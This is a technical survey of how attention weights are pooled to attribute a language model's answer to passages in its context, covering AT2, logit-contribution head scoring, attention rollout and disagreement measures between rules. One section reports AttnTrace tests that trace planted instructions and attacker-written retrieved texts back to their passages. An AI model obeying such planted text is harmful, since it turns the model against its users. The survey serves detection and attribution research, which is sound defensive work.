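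1. Take 2,000 example prompts and let the model answer each one. Compute how much attention each head gives to every token of the context, treating each token as its own passage.
2. For each example, make 32 random removals. Each one hides every context token with probability 1/2.
3. For each removal, record the probability $p$ that the model now gives to a sentence of its original answer, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, which suits a linear prediction better.
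4. Add up the scores of the tokens that remain after each removal. Adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the values from step 3.

All coefficients start equal, so the fit begins from the plain average and departs from it only where this improves the predictions. Because doubling all the coefficients would leave the correlation unchanged, a fitted score is meaningful only relative to the other passages' scores and isn't a percentage of attention.

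Coefficients can also be negative, which could let the fit correct for length. In the earlier model of passage length, a head that responds to evidence gives a passage a score of $e + bn$, where $bn$ is background that grows with length. If a second head gives only background, $b'n$, a coefficient of $-b/b'$ on that head cancels the length effect and leaves $e$. This would work like calibration with an empty question, without needing one. Whether the fitted coefficients do this is an open question.

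Fitting AT2 requires 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half as long as a single run, even when AT2 has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite requires at least 32 runs for every answer, so AT2 uses less total compute after about 2,000 answers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three sets of questions, with 400 examples from each. They measured the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, scoring both sentences and tokens. AT2 beat the equal average throughout and performed about as well as methods that remove text many times for each answer. A third model, trained to reason before it answers, gave similar results when the sources included its own reasoning.

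The coefficients help some models more than others. The equal average did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, and in the 2024 tests it had also done much worse on a Phi model than on a Llama model. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked for the length of a football kicker's shortest field goal and listed his three field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly these three numbers, while the equal average ranked a seemingly arbitrary token highest.

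The layer pattern may explain this. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so an average over all layers includes many heads of little use. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are more spread out, so the average may lose less. This is a guess based on only a few models.

The tests probably favor AT2 somewhat, since it is trained to predict the effects of random removals and the linear datamodeling score measures how well a method predicts those effects. AT2 would also share the weaknesses of removal tests, since passages that repeat what the model already knows provide little signal for fitting the coefficients.

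A small coefficient doesn't prove that a head is unimportant. If two heads attend to the same tokens, the fit can divide the weight between them in almost any proportion without changing the predictions.

### Do the chosen heads work on other tasks?

The evidence so far suggests that the best heads change little between similar tasks, so choosing them may not require new labeled examples or new removals each time. AT2 performed about as well when its coefficients were fitted on general instructions that came with a context as when they were fitted on the target task. It also worked on sentences, although the fitting had used single tokens. Its results on texts inserted into a prompt are mixed, however.

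The re-ranking heads are similarly stable. Zhang and colleagues chose 64 heads using each of three separate samples of 128 questions, and any two of the lists shared at least 50 heads. Heads chosen using questions about chat histories also improved the search for evidence in books. Tran and colleagues chose heads using biomedical, scientific, financial and fact-checking questions, and the average score across the BEIR datasets changed by at most 0.3 points.

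The length of the prompts used to choose heads matters somewhat more. On two search datasets with 128,000-token prompts, Llama-3.1 8B scored 56.5 with all heads, 63.9 with heads chosen on 32,000-token prompts, and 67.2 with heads chosen at the full length.

All of these re-ranking tests use the question's attention to find relevant text. None checks whether the same heads also show which passage an answer came from, so using a published list of re-ranking heads for attribution would be risky without a removal test.

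### What does a head write?

Every method that selects heads by their attention alone ignores what information each head adds to the model's vectors. Two heads can attend to the same word and add completely different information.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure this effect directly. A matrix $W_O$ converts a head's weighted value vectors $v_j$ into the form that the layer adds to its input. To choose its next word, the model compares its final vector with a vector $u_y$ for each possible token $y$. The product of the two is the token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability. The direct contribution of token $j$, through head $h$, to the logit of answer token $y$ is therefore

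$$\phi^{(h)}_{t,j} = A^{(h)}_{t,j}\; u_y^{\top} W^{(h)}_O v^{(h)}_j$$

In one of their illustrations, the answer to a question is "Yuki", and the clue in the text is "Eiffel Tower". One head gives the clue 0.30 of its attention but adds nothing that favors "Yuki". Another gives it only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". Selecting heads by attention would favor the first, although only the second helps with the answer.

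The method scores a head by comparing the relevant sentence with the rest of the context. If $N$ is the set of tokens in the relevant sentence and $R$ contains all other tokens, the head's score is the average over correct answer tokens of

$$\sum_{j \in N}\phi^{(h)}_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{|N|}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R}\phi^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

The fraction scales the second sum to the length of the relevant sentence. A head that favors the answer regardless of which tokens it attends to gets a score near zero.

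Gema and colleagues tested the selection on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the answer depends on the meaning of a sentence and the question may share no words with it. They disabled the top heads by replacing part of each head's input with its average value, then compared the model's answers with the correct ones by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. With 50 heads of Qwen3-8B disabled, the results were:

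| How the disabled heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying heads, chosen on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copying heads, chosen on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the relevant sentence compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the logit, with the same comparison | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The fourth row uses the same formula as the last row, but with the plain attention weight in place of $\phi$. This version accounts for about half of the improvement over the copying heads, so comparing relevant text with the rest seems to matter about as much as measuring what a head writes.

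The results on other models are less clear. Choosing heads by their contribution to the logit worked better than choosing them by attention on three of the six models and about equally well on two. It worked worse on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads chosen by logit contribution left a score of 0.369, compared with 0.118 for heads chosen by attention. Gema and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is reliability across models.

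The result could be circular, because removing heads that raise the answer's logit will lower that logit. To check for this, they disabled other heads whose contributions to the logit were also large but came mostly from text outside the relevant sentence. This did no more damage than disabling random heads. Disabling the selected heads also left the model's general knowledge and arithmetic mostly intact.

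The logit method counts only what a head adds directly to the output, so it may miss a head in an early layer that finds a fact for later heads to process. This might explain why many of the selected heads are in late layers, especially in the Qwen3 models. Further checks on three models also pointed to late layers, but often to different heads. On Qwen3-8B, a method that measures a head's total effect shared only two of its top ten heads with the logit method.

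AT2 partly answers the objection without looking at what heads write. If a head's attention has no bearing on the answer, it won't help predict the effects of removals, so the fit should not give it a large coefficient. But each head's coefficient is the same for every token, while the head may add a lot of information from one token and almost none from another with the same attention weight.

Logit contributions could also score passages directly, by adding up $\phi$ over a passage's tokens and over all heads. A passage that made the answer less likely could then get a negative score, which is impossible with attention mass. Gema and colleagues test only the choice of heads, so it is unknown whether such a score would rank passages better than AT2.

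## What does multiplying attention through dozens of layers do to the ranking?

Even a rule that chooses its heads carefully counts only the attention that answer tokens give directly to a passage. By the upper layers, a token's vector also holds information from other tokens, so direct attention can lead to the wrong passage being ranked first. Suppose passage A names a company's new director, and passage B describes "the new director's" plans. In the lower layers, B's tokens may pick up the name from A. If the answer tokens then attend to B in the upper layers, B ranks first even though the name came from A.

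Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to follow these indirect paths. It mixes each layer's head-averaged matrix $\bar A_\ell$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplies the results from the first layer up:

$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 \bar A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R_1 = \hat A_1, \qquad R_\ell = \hat A_\ell\, R_{\ell-1}$$

In a model with $L$ layers, row $t$ of $R_L$ gives each input token's share of the credit for token $t$'s final vector. Each row sums to 1. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' shares, averaged over the answer tokens.

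The order of multiplication matters because a token can pass on only what it has already collected. Take a model with three layers and passages A and B, each one token long. In layers 1 and 2, B's token gives all its attention to A's token, while the answer token attends only to itself. In layer 3, the answer token gives all its attention to B's token.

| Rule | Passage A | Passage B |
| --- | --- | --- |
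| Direct attention, averaged over layers | 0 | 0.333 |
| Rollout, $\hat A_3 \hat A_2 \hat A_1$ | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Rollout in reverse, $\hat A_1 \hat A_2 \hat A_3$ | 0 | 0.500 |

Rollout gives A most of the credit because B's vector came mostly from A by the time the answer attended to B. Multiplying in the reverse order gives A no credit, as if the answer had attended to B before B collected anything. Reversing the product is an easy mistake to make. In the appendix to ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the recursion in the right order but write out the product in reverse.

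### How depth changes the scores

Rollout scores for other tokens shrink quickly with depth when many tokens attend to the first token of the prompt. If half of each token's attention goes there, the half-and-half mix moves a quarter of the remaining credit to the first token at every layer. That credit stays there because the first token can attend only to itself. The share left for all other tokens is therefore $0.75^L$, or about 0.0001 after 32 layers.

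Assuming that half the attention goes to the first token is cautious for a large model. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical Llama 405B prompt. At exactly 80%, the share left for all other tokens would be about 0.00000008 after 32 layers.

This collapse doesn't necessarily reorder the passages. If every token gives the same share of its attention to the first token, every passage's score shrinks by the same factor, and dropping the first token and rescaling the rest restores the proportions. The practical risk is rounding, because when 0.0001 is spread over 32,000 tokens, the average token's score is about 0.000000003, which a common 16-bit number format rounds to zero. But the ranking can change if tokens in some passages give a larger share to the first token than tokens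 in others do.

Credit that moves from later passages to earlier ones can also change the ranking. Suppose again that every token gives half of its attention to the first token. The answer tokens give 0.06 to passage B, 0.02 to the earlier passage A, and the rest to the answer itself. B's tokens give 0.10 to A and 0.40 to B, and A's tokens give their other half to A. If these shares are the same in every layer, rollout divides the credit that isn't on the first token as follows:

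| Layers multiplied | Passage A | Passage B | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3% | 4.0% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 13.3% | 80.3% |
| 12 | 23.9% | 24.3% | 51.8% |
| 32 | 63.7% | 19.0% | 17.3% |

The answer's tokens attend directly to B three times as much as to A, but A's score passes B's at the 13th layer. If B's tokens did not attend to A, B's score would stay three times as high as A's at any depth. A never passes credit to B, because A's tokens cannot attend to text that comes after them.

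Whether this reversal is right depends on why B's tokens attend to A, which the attention weights don't show. A deserves the credit if those tokens take the director's name from it. But if they give A a little background attention only because it is in the context, rollout has compounded that attention over 32 layers and wrongly ranked A first.

### Why the credit moves toward the start

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this drift has a limit. In a causal model, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the product of the attention matrices puts all its weight on the first token as the number of layers grows. For any later token $j$, the weight after $t$ layers is at most

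$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The softmax never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero, so every layer passes at least a little credit back to earlier tokens, and the first token keeps whatever it receives.

The proof assumes a single head per layer and no residual connection. It also requires bounds on the matrices that produce the raw attention scores and on the accumulated effect of the matrices that produce the value vectors. Wu and colleagues proved the same limit for models in which each token attends only to a fixed window of recent text, though convergence is slower.

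We can infer little about 32 layers from a limit, particularly since $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than one divided by the number of tokens. But a simple case shows how strong the drift can be. Suppose every token in a 32,000-token prompt spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Under the half-and-half mix, each layer multiplies the average distance of the credit from the first token by 0.75. After 32 layers, credit that started at the last token is on average only about three tokens from the first. If the prompt consists of 100 equal passages, rollout gives the first one about 99% of the credit or more, even though the attention contains no information about the source. Averaging direct attention gives each passage 1%.

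Heavy attention to the first token slows this drift among the other tokens, because it leaves less attention to pass credit between them. If each token gives half of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens it can attend to, the credit outside the first token lies on average about 94 tokens from the start. With 80% on the first token, the average distance is about 2,000 tokens, which is still in the first tenth of the prompt. This fits the argument by Barbero and colleagues that models learn to attend to the first token because doing so limits how much information mixes between the other tokens.

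Barbero and colleagues also give rollout some theoretical support by proving an upper bound on how strongly a small change in one input token can affect another token's final vector. Apart from a constant, the bound sums the products of attention weights along every path between the two tokens, much as rollout does. But an upper bound doesn't show that the actual influence is proportional to those products, and the derivation leaves out how the change would alter the attention weights.

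Rollout also ignores the value vectors. In one head of Gemma 7B, the first token had the shortest value vector, but rollout would still credit it for all the attention it received.

### A better estimate of the residual connection

The half-and-half mix assumes that attention contributes as much to a token's vector as what the vector already held. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace it with a mix measured in each layer:

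$$\hat A_\ell = (1-\lambda_\ell)\,I + \lambda_\ell A_\ell, \qquad \lambda_\ell = \frac{\|X_\ell\| + \|U_\ell\| - \|X_{\ell-1}\|}{2\,\|X_\ell\|}$$

$X_{\ell-1}$ contains the token vectors before the attention update $U_\ell$, $X_\ell$ is the sum of the two, and the bars denote length. The numerator is the length of the update plus the amount by which it lengthens the existing vectors. If the vectors have length 10 and the update has length 2, at right angles to them, $\lambda$ is 0.11. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 in all 32 layers and half of the attention in each layer went to the first token, 19% of the credit would remain on other tokens instead of 0.01%.

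Herasimchyk and colleagues also extended the convergence theorem. The credit still collapses onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_\ell$ grows without limit as layers are added, as it does for any fixed mix such as half and half. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some of the credit. The theorem assumes bounded query and key matrices, a limited range of positional bias, and value matrices whose excess growth is limited once the mix is taken into account. It can't be used to determine whether a particular model has collapsed, because real models have a finite number of layers, but it shows that including the residual connection isn't enough to prevent the collapse.

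For a finite number of layers, they show that each additional layer moves credit toward earlier tokens, as does a larger $\lambda$. Positional encodings that favor recent tokens have the opposite effect. These results assume that attention from later tokens falls later in the prompt. Attention averaged over many texts very nearly meets this condition. Attention for a single answer can violate it by focusing strongly on one early passage, in which case the drift could weaken or even reverse.

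Their test compared three mixes on ten models with 28 to 80 layers, using texts of 256 tokens. For each input position, they measured how much a small change to the token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) would alter the probability of the predicted next token, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. They then calculated how far, as a fraction of the text's length, one would have to move rollout's credit on average to match the measured influence. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the distances were:

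| Mix | Average distance |
| --- | --- |
| Attention only, no residual connection | 0.62 |
| Half attention, half identity | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

The half-and-half mix barely improves on leaving out the residual connection, which suggests that it also puts almost all the credit near the first token. In the two models that Herasimchyk and colleagues show in detail, the measured influence is instead high at both ends of the text and lower in the middle. The measured mix produces a similar shape. They report that the measured mix also closely matches the effects of blanking out tokens, and that it predicted the direction of the shift in all 24 comparisons where they made the attention updates stronger or weaker.

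The comparison is good evidence against the half-and-half mix, since only the mix differs between the three versions. It is much weaker evidence that the new version can identify an answer's source. The test concerns average influence by position, and for half of the models the researchers removed the content from the attention scores. A rollout built that way gives the same scores to any two prompts with the same length and mixes, whatever the passages contain. Researchers still need to test whether measured mixes improve the ranking for individual answers in long contexts.

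### How has rollout performed in tests?

Evidence from attribution tests on causal models is mostly unfavorable to rollout. In the 2024 ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept plain average attention in the main comparison and moved rollout to the appendix with other baselines they found less effective. The appendix covers Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, and ContextCite beat rollout on both the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. However, the appendix shows these results only as charts, without numbers for the gap between rollout and plain averaging. If the code multiplied the attention matrices in the reversed order given in the paper's text, the comparison would also have put rollout at a disadvantage.

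Earlier results on BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once, were more encouraging for a modified rollout. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, replaced each attention weight with the length of the vector that the token contributes through the heads. They also measured the residual connection's share, and their full method accounts for the two normalization steps in each layer. They tested these changes on sentiment (SST-2), logical inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain), using the rank correlation with a gradient-based measure of each token's importance:

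| What rollout multiplies | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights, half-and-half mix | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half-and-half mix | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GlobEnc, with both normalization steps | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Standard rollout was useless or misleading on two of the three tasks. Vector lengths and a measured residual each helped, and using both helped most, which agrees with what Herasimchyk and colleagues later found about the mix. But including only the first of the two normalization steps lowered the correlations to between −0.21 and 0.08.

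These gains may not carry over to long contexts in current chat models. BERT-base has only 12 layers, and the tests used short texts. Its tokens can also attend in both directions, so credit can return from the first token and doesn't have to accumulate there. In such a model, multiplying through too many layers would instead make the rows of the product more alike, until every token appears to have the same sources. The tests also measured agreement with another attribution method, which doesn't prove that removing the highest-scoring words would change the prediction.

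Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested rollout on Llama 3.1-8B against their own alternative, MACS. MACS never multiplies matrices, so it doesn't follow paths through other tokens. It takes the highest weight $m_{\ell,i}$ that any head in layer $\ell$ gives to input token $i$, after adding an equal portion of the attention on earlier answer tokens to every input token. It then multiplies across layers:

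$$\text{score}(i) = \prod_{\ell}\bigl(\alpha\, m_{\ell,i} + 1 - \alpha\bigr), \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

The constant $1-\alpha$ prevents one layer with almost no attention from wiping out a token's score.

The main test used 350 questions whose answers appear in short texts averaging 169 tokens. Answer location, which has a maximum of 1, measures how highly a method ranks the answer's tokens in the text. Removal gain measures how much more the output changes when the highest-scoring tokens are hidden first than when the lowest-scoring ones are.

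| Method | Answer location | Removal gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan, which suppresses attention to each token in turn | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP, which traces the output backward through the model | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout was only slightly better than chance at locating the answer, even in these short texts. It did somewhat better than AtMan in the removal test, but far worse than the other two methods. For answer location, Lan and colleagues scored each method only at the generated token where it performed best. A user couldn't pick that token without already knowing the answer, so all the location scores are optimistic.

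MACS's advantage over rollout can't come mainly from taking the strongest head, because averaging the heads still scored 0.570. Requiring consistent attention across layers doesn't seem essential either, because MACS scored 0.599 with $\alpha = 0.2$. At that setting, each layer's factor is $0.8 + 0.2m$, where $m$ is the token's weight in that layer, and multiplying these factors ranks tokens almost exactly as adding up the weights would. A plain sum over layers might therefore have done nearly as well as the product, but the baselines included neither a plain sum nor plain average attention.

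Many attribution methods do worse on longer contexts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a password in irrelevant text, asked the model for it, and calculated what share of the attribution went to the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. Their first test used LLaMA-2-7B with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, and rollout was one of the methods tested. Every method's share fell steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens, and several were close to chance beyond 2,000.

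The tests at 10,000 tokens cover two gradient methods, TokenSHAP, TDD, AtMan, AT2 and a new method by Zhang and colleagues, which learns how much extra attention each token needs to make the answer more likely. For a single output token, the six existing methods put only about 1% to 6% of their scores on the relevant text, and the new method put about 15%. Rollout plausibly fails at this length too, but the tests did not include it or plain average attention.

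A low share doesn't necessarily mean the passage ranking is wrong. With Mistral-7B at 10,000 tokens, AT2 put 5.6% of its total score on relevant text that made up 0.7% of the prompt, almost eight times as much per token as an even spread. The passage with the password could still rank first if the other 94% was spread over many passages. The measure also suits rollout poorly, because if the first token counts as part of the instructions, rollout would get a perfect score by putting all its weight on that token.

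### What does rollout cost at 32,000 tokens?

Averaging direct attention requires only the rows for the answer tokens, but rollout also requires the attention among the context tokens. At 32,000 tokens, one head's attention matrix in one layer has about a billion entries, half of them zero because tokens can't attend to later text. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore has about 520 billion weights that can be above zero, roughly 80 times as many as in the rows for a 200-token answer over the same context.

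Storing even one head-averaged matrix per layer would take about 66 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Multiplying two of these matrices in the ordinary way takes about 33 trillion multiplications. Lan and colleagues ran into memory limits with much shorter texts. On news articles of up to 3,936 tokens, rollout's peak memory averaged 42.6 gigabytes, compared with 16.1 for generating the summary alone and 18.0 for MACS. The rollout average excludes some of the longer articles because rollout ran out of memory on them.

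Most of this work is unnecessary, because an attribution score uses only the answer's rows of the final product. Herasimchyk and colleagues define their scores by the last token's row alone. To calculate such a row $r$ without the full product, a program can work backward from the top layer:

1. Set $r$ to 1 at the answer token and 0 everywhere else.
2. Replace $r$ with $r\hat A_L$, then multiply by $\hat A_{L-1}$, and continue down to $\hat A_1$.
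3. Add up the entries of $r$ that belong to each passage.

This gives the same scores as the full product, but each layer takes about a billion multiplications instead of 33 trillion. Averaging over 200 answer tokens takes no more computation than reading one, because $r$ can start with 1/200 at each of them.

The program still has to compute every layer's attention weights over the whole context. But it can do this a few hundred rows at a time and discard each block after use, so memory no longer has to grow with the square of the context length. The memory failures that Lan and colleagues observed therefore came from how they computed rollout and could be avoided. Rollout would still drift toward early passages, because this calculation produces exactly the same ranking.

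## How often do these choices alone change which passage comes first?

A researcher could measure this directly by having one model answer a question from one prompt, saving the attention weights, and applying many pooling rules to them. Any difference in the top passage would come from the pooling. None of the studies discussed so far reports how often the top passage changes, although such figures may exist elsewhere. Some report how accurate two rules were on the same questions, which is enough to calculate a minimum frequency.

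### Three measures of disagreement

The flip rate is the share of questions on which two rules put different passages first. If the sum and the mean give different top passages on 3 of 20 questions, the flip rate is 15%.

Top-k overlap is the share of passages that two top-k lists have in common, regardless of order. Two top-five lists with four passages in common have an overlap of 80%.

Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings by checking, for every pair of passages, whether both rankings put the same one higher. If $C$ pairs are in the same order, $D$ pairs are in opposite orders and there are $n$ passages without ties, then

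$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The three measures can give different impressions of the same rankings. In the earlier example with three passages, ranking by sum gave A, B, C; by mean, B, A, C; by maximum, C, B, A; and by top-5 mean, B, C, A.

| Rules compared | Same passage first? | Top-2 overlap | Kendall's tau |
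| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum and mean | no | 100% | 0.33 |
| Mean and top-5 mean | yes | 50% | 0.33 |
| Sum and maximum | no | 50% | −1 |

The first two rows have the same tau, but only the sum and the mean disagree about first place.

The measures can diverge even more in a long context. With 100 passages, swapping only the top two counts as a flip but lowers tau to just 0.9996. If two rules rank the same passages first and second but order the other 98 at random, there is no flip, yet tau averages 0.04. The flip rate is therefore better for someone who checks only the top passage, and top-5 overlap is better for someone who reads five. Overlap also depends on the number of candidates. Two random top-five lists share 10% of their passages on average with 50 candidates and 33% with 15.

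### What accuracy figures imply about flips

Suppose each question has one correct passage, and two rules put it first on shares $a$ and $b$ of the questions. Their flip rate $F$ must then satisfy

$$|a-b| \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min(1,\; 2-a-b)$$

With accuracies of 80% and 85% on 100 questions, the rules make 20 and 15 errors. The flip rate could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. It is 5% if the second rule's 15 errors are all among the first rule's 20 and both choose the same wrong passage each time, and 35% if they never err on the same question. If the errors were independent, it would be between 29% and 32%. Even two rules that are both 80% accurate could disagree on up to 40% of questions.

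The lower limit still holds when several passages are correct, because two rules that choose the same passage are either both right or both wrong. Applied to results from earlier sections, it gives a minimum for each of three pooling choices:

| What changed | Accuracy of the two rules | Minimum disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum or maximum over a passage's tokens (*InfoMem*) | 18–38% and 58–69% | 20% |
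| Attention from the target words alone or with related words (Ding and colleagues, QuoteSum, Qwen2) | 79.4% and 93.3% | 14% |
| All heads or eight contrastive heads, plain sum (Tran and colleagues, Mistral 7B) | 27.3% and 56.0% | 29% |

The accuracies in the first row are ranges because *InfoMem* reports only mean reciprocal ranks. The last row covers only the relative order of the right document and the longest wrong one, so it doesn't show how often first place changes.

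These minimums show that pooling choices alone can change which passage comes first for a sizeable share of questions. But two of the tests were unusually hard. *InfoMem* used near-identical false passages, and Tran and colleagues selected extreme differences in length. As noted earlier, it is also unclear how many cases Tran and colleagues used. The QuoteSum test is closer to ordinary use, although its answers mostly copy their sources word for word. Its flip rate was between 14% and 27% if each question has one correct passage.

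### Plain attention and AT2 in AttnTrace

The tests in *AttnTrace* compare two attention methods on the same data, but they change two steps of the pooling rule at once. The plain baseline weights all heads equally and averages over a passage's tokens. AT2 uses its fitted coefficients and, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues define it, sums over the tokens. The table shows precision, here the share of the five reported passages that contained planted text:

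| Dataset | Llama-3.1 8B, plain | Llama-3.1 8B, AT2 | Qwen-2 7B, plain | Qwen-2 7B, AT2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

AT2 is better with both models on the first three datasets, which contain long documents that have planted instructions and are cut into 100-word chunks. The last three contain separate retrieved texts, some of which an attacker wrote to support a false answer. On these, AT2 is clearly worse with Llama and slightly worse or tied with Qwen.

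Summing and averaging should rank the 100-word chunks almost identically, so AT2's advantage on them probably comes from its head coefficients. The retrieved texts in the last three datasets can differ in length, so summing instead of averaging could also affect the ranking there.

AT2's precision may have been lower because the planted texts were shorter than the genuine ones. The only planted text that *AttnTrace* prints has 49 words. To rank above a genuine text of 100 words, it would need slightly more than twice as much attention per word under a sum, but only a higher average under a mean. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give the lengths of the retrieved texts.

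The results for Qwen suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. Both models were tested on the same datasets, but AT2's deficit on NaturalQuestions was 21 points with Llama and 5 with Qwen. Length could affect the two models to different degrees if they spread their background attention differently, but the fitted coefficients could also suit one model less well than the other.

*AttnTrace* offers two other explanations, that the important heads vary between tasks and that attention is dispersed over several planted texts. The first is plausible. The paper used AT2's public code with default settings but doesn't specify which data the coefficients were fitted on, and an example from MadryLab, which publishes the code, loads pre-fitted coefficients. Dispersion is a less convincing reason for the reversal, because each question had five planted texts on all six datasets and dispersion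 affects the plain average too.

Two more runs per dataset would separate the effects. For NaturalQuestions with Llama, if the public code sums as the AT2 paper describes, the published results fill only half of this table:

| Head weights | Average over tokens | Sum over tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.87 | not reported |
| AT2 coefficients | not reported | 0.66 |

The length rule would be enough to explain the drop if equal heads with a sum also scored about 0.66, and the coefficients would be enough if AT2 with an average did. Checking how the code pools tokens and measuring the planted and genuine texts would also help. The public demo of *AttnTrace* runs only its own method, so it can't be used to test AT2.

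Even a complete table of this kind wouldn't give the flip rate, because with five planted texts per question, two rules can both have perfect precision and still put different texts first every time. The precision figures put bounds on the top-5 overlap. On NaturalQuestions with Llama, the plain average found a mean of 4.35 of the five planted texts per question and AT2 found 3.30, so their lists must have shared between 53% and 79% of their passages on average. The flip rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

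Precision also depends on how many passages count as correct. In another test, *AttnTrace* planted an instruction three times in each document and reported five passages. Its precision was 0.91 when the passages were sentences, 0.69 with 100-word chunks and 0.57 with paragraphs. With three malicious paragraphs and five reported ones, precision can't exceed 0.60, so most of this decline occurs because fewer passages count as correct. For all three passage types, removing the reported passages reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3% or less.

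### Disagreement between attribution methods

Researchers have studied disagreement between attribution methods more than disagreement between pooling rules. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) show in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that the measured amount of disagreement depends partly on how many items each method has to list. They applied six methods to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four methods used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token, two changed the input and measured the effect, and none used attention weights.

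The agreement measure for two methods equals $k$ divided by the number of different tokens in their two top-k lists combined. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no tokens in common score 0.5. At $k = 1$, average agreement is $1 - F/2$, where $F$ is the flip rate, so the flip rate can be calculated from the average agreement.

The two methods that changed the input agreed most with each other, especially at small values of $k$. Pairs that included either of two particular gradient methods agreed least, but their agreement rose as $k$ increased. Some rise is inevitable, because any two methods agree completely once $k$ reaches the length of the sentence. The ranking of the pairs isn't settled, because an earlier study found that the gradient methods agreed more with one another.

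Kamp and colleagues then let each method list only its peaks, meaning tokens that score above both neighbors and above the sentence's average. One method listed 4.5 tokens per sentence on average and another 7.3. The two least consistent gradient methods agreed more with the others than when $k$ was fixed at 4, so some of the apparent disagreement came from forcing every method to list the same number of tokens. A flip rate has a similar weakness because it requires every rule to choose one passage, even if the top two are nearly tied.

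Methods can also disagree because they respond differently to a passage's position. When Sun and colleagues gave models two passages with conflicting false answers, methods that masked tokens or used gradients tended to favor the later passage. Attention and MechLight, which reads attention from heads important for using the context, favored the earlier one. The researchers also tested the passages in reverse order to control for position.

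*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rules of AttnLRP, a backward-tracing method, can produce different attribution scores for two networks that compute the same function but are implemented differently.

None of these results can be used to estimate the flip rate between attention pooling rules, because gradients, removals and attention weights are different measurements, whereas pooling rules all start from the same attention weights. Two pooling rules might therefore agree more often than two methods do, but the minimums in the earlier table show that they can still disagree on many questions. More agreement also wouldn't prove that the rules are right, since two rules that both favor the earlier passage can agree on the wrong one.

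### A grid of 48 pooling rules

A test that varies three choices separately and in combination could measure how much each one matters:

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Combining the passage's tokens | sum, mean, maximum, top-5 mean |
| Weighting the heads | all equal, last third of the layers, 16 heads with the highest QRscore, AT2 coefficients |
| Reading from the answer | all tokens, the sentence with the claim, the ten tokens that depend most on the context |

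This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 scores for every passage. The test should combine heads and answer tokens before applying the token operator, because the order can change the result. The QRscore heads should be selected, and the AT2 coefficients fitted, on questions outside the test set.

The 48 rules form 1,128 pairs, of which 192 differ in a single choice. In 72 of these pairs only the token operator changes, in another 72 only the heads change, and in 48 only the answer tokens change. The average flip rate within each group would measure how much each choice matters on its own. The other pairs would show whether the effects add up or cancel out.

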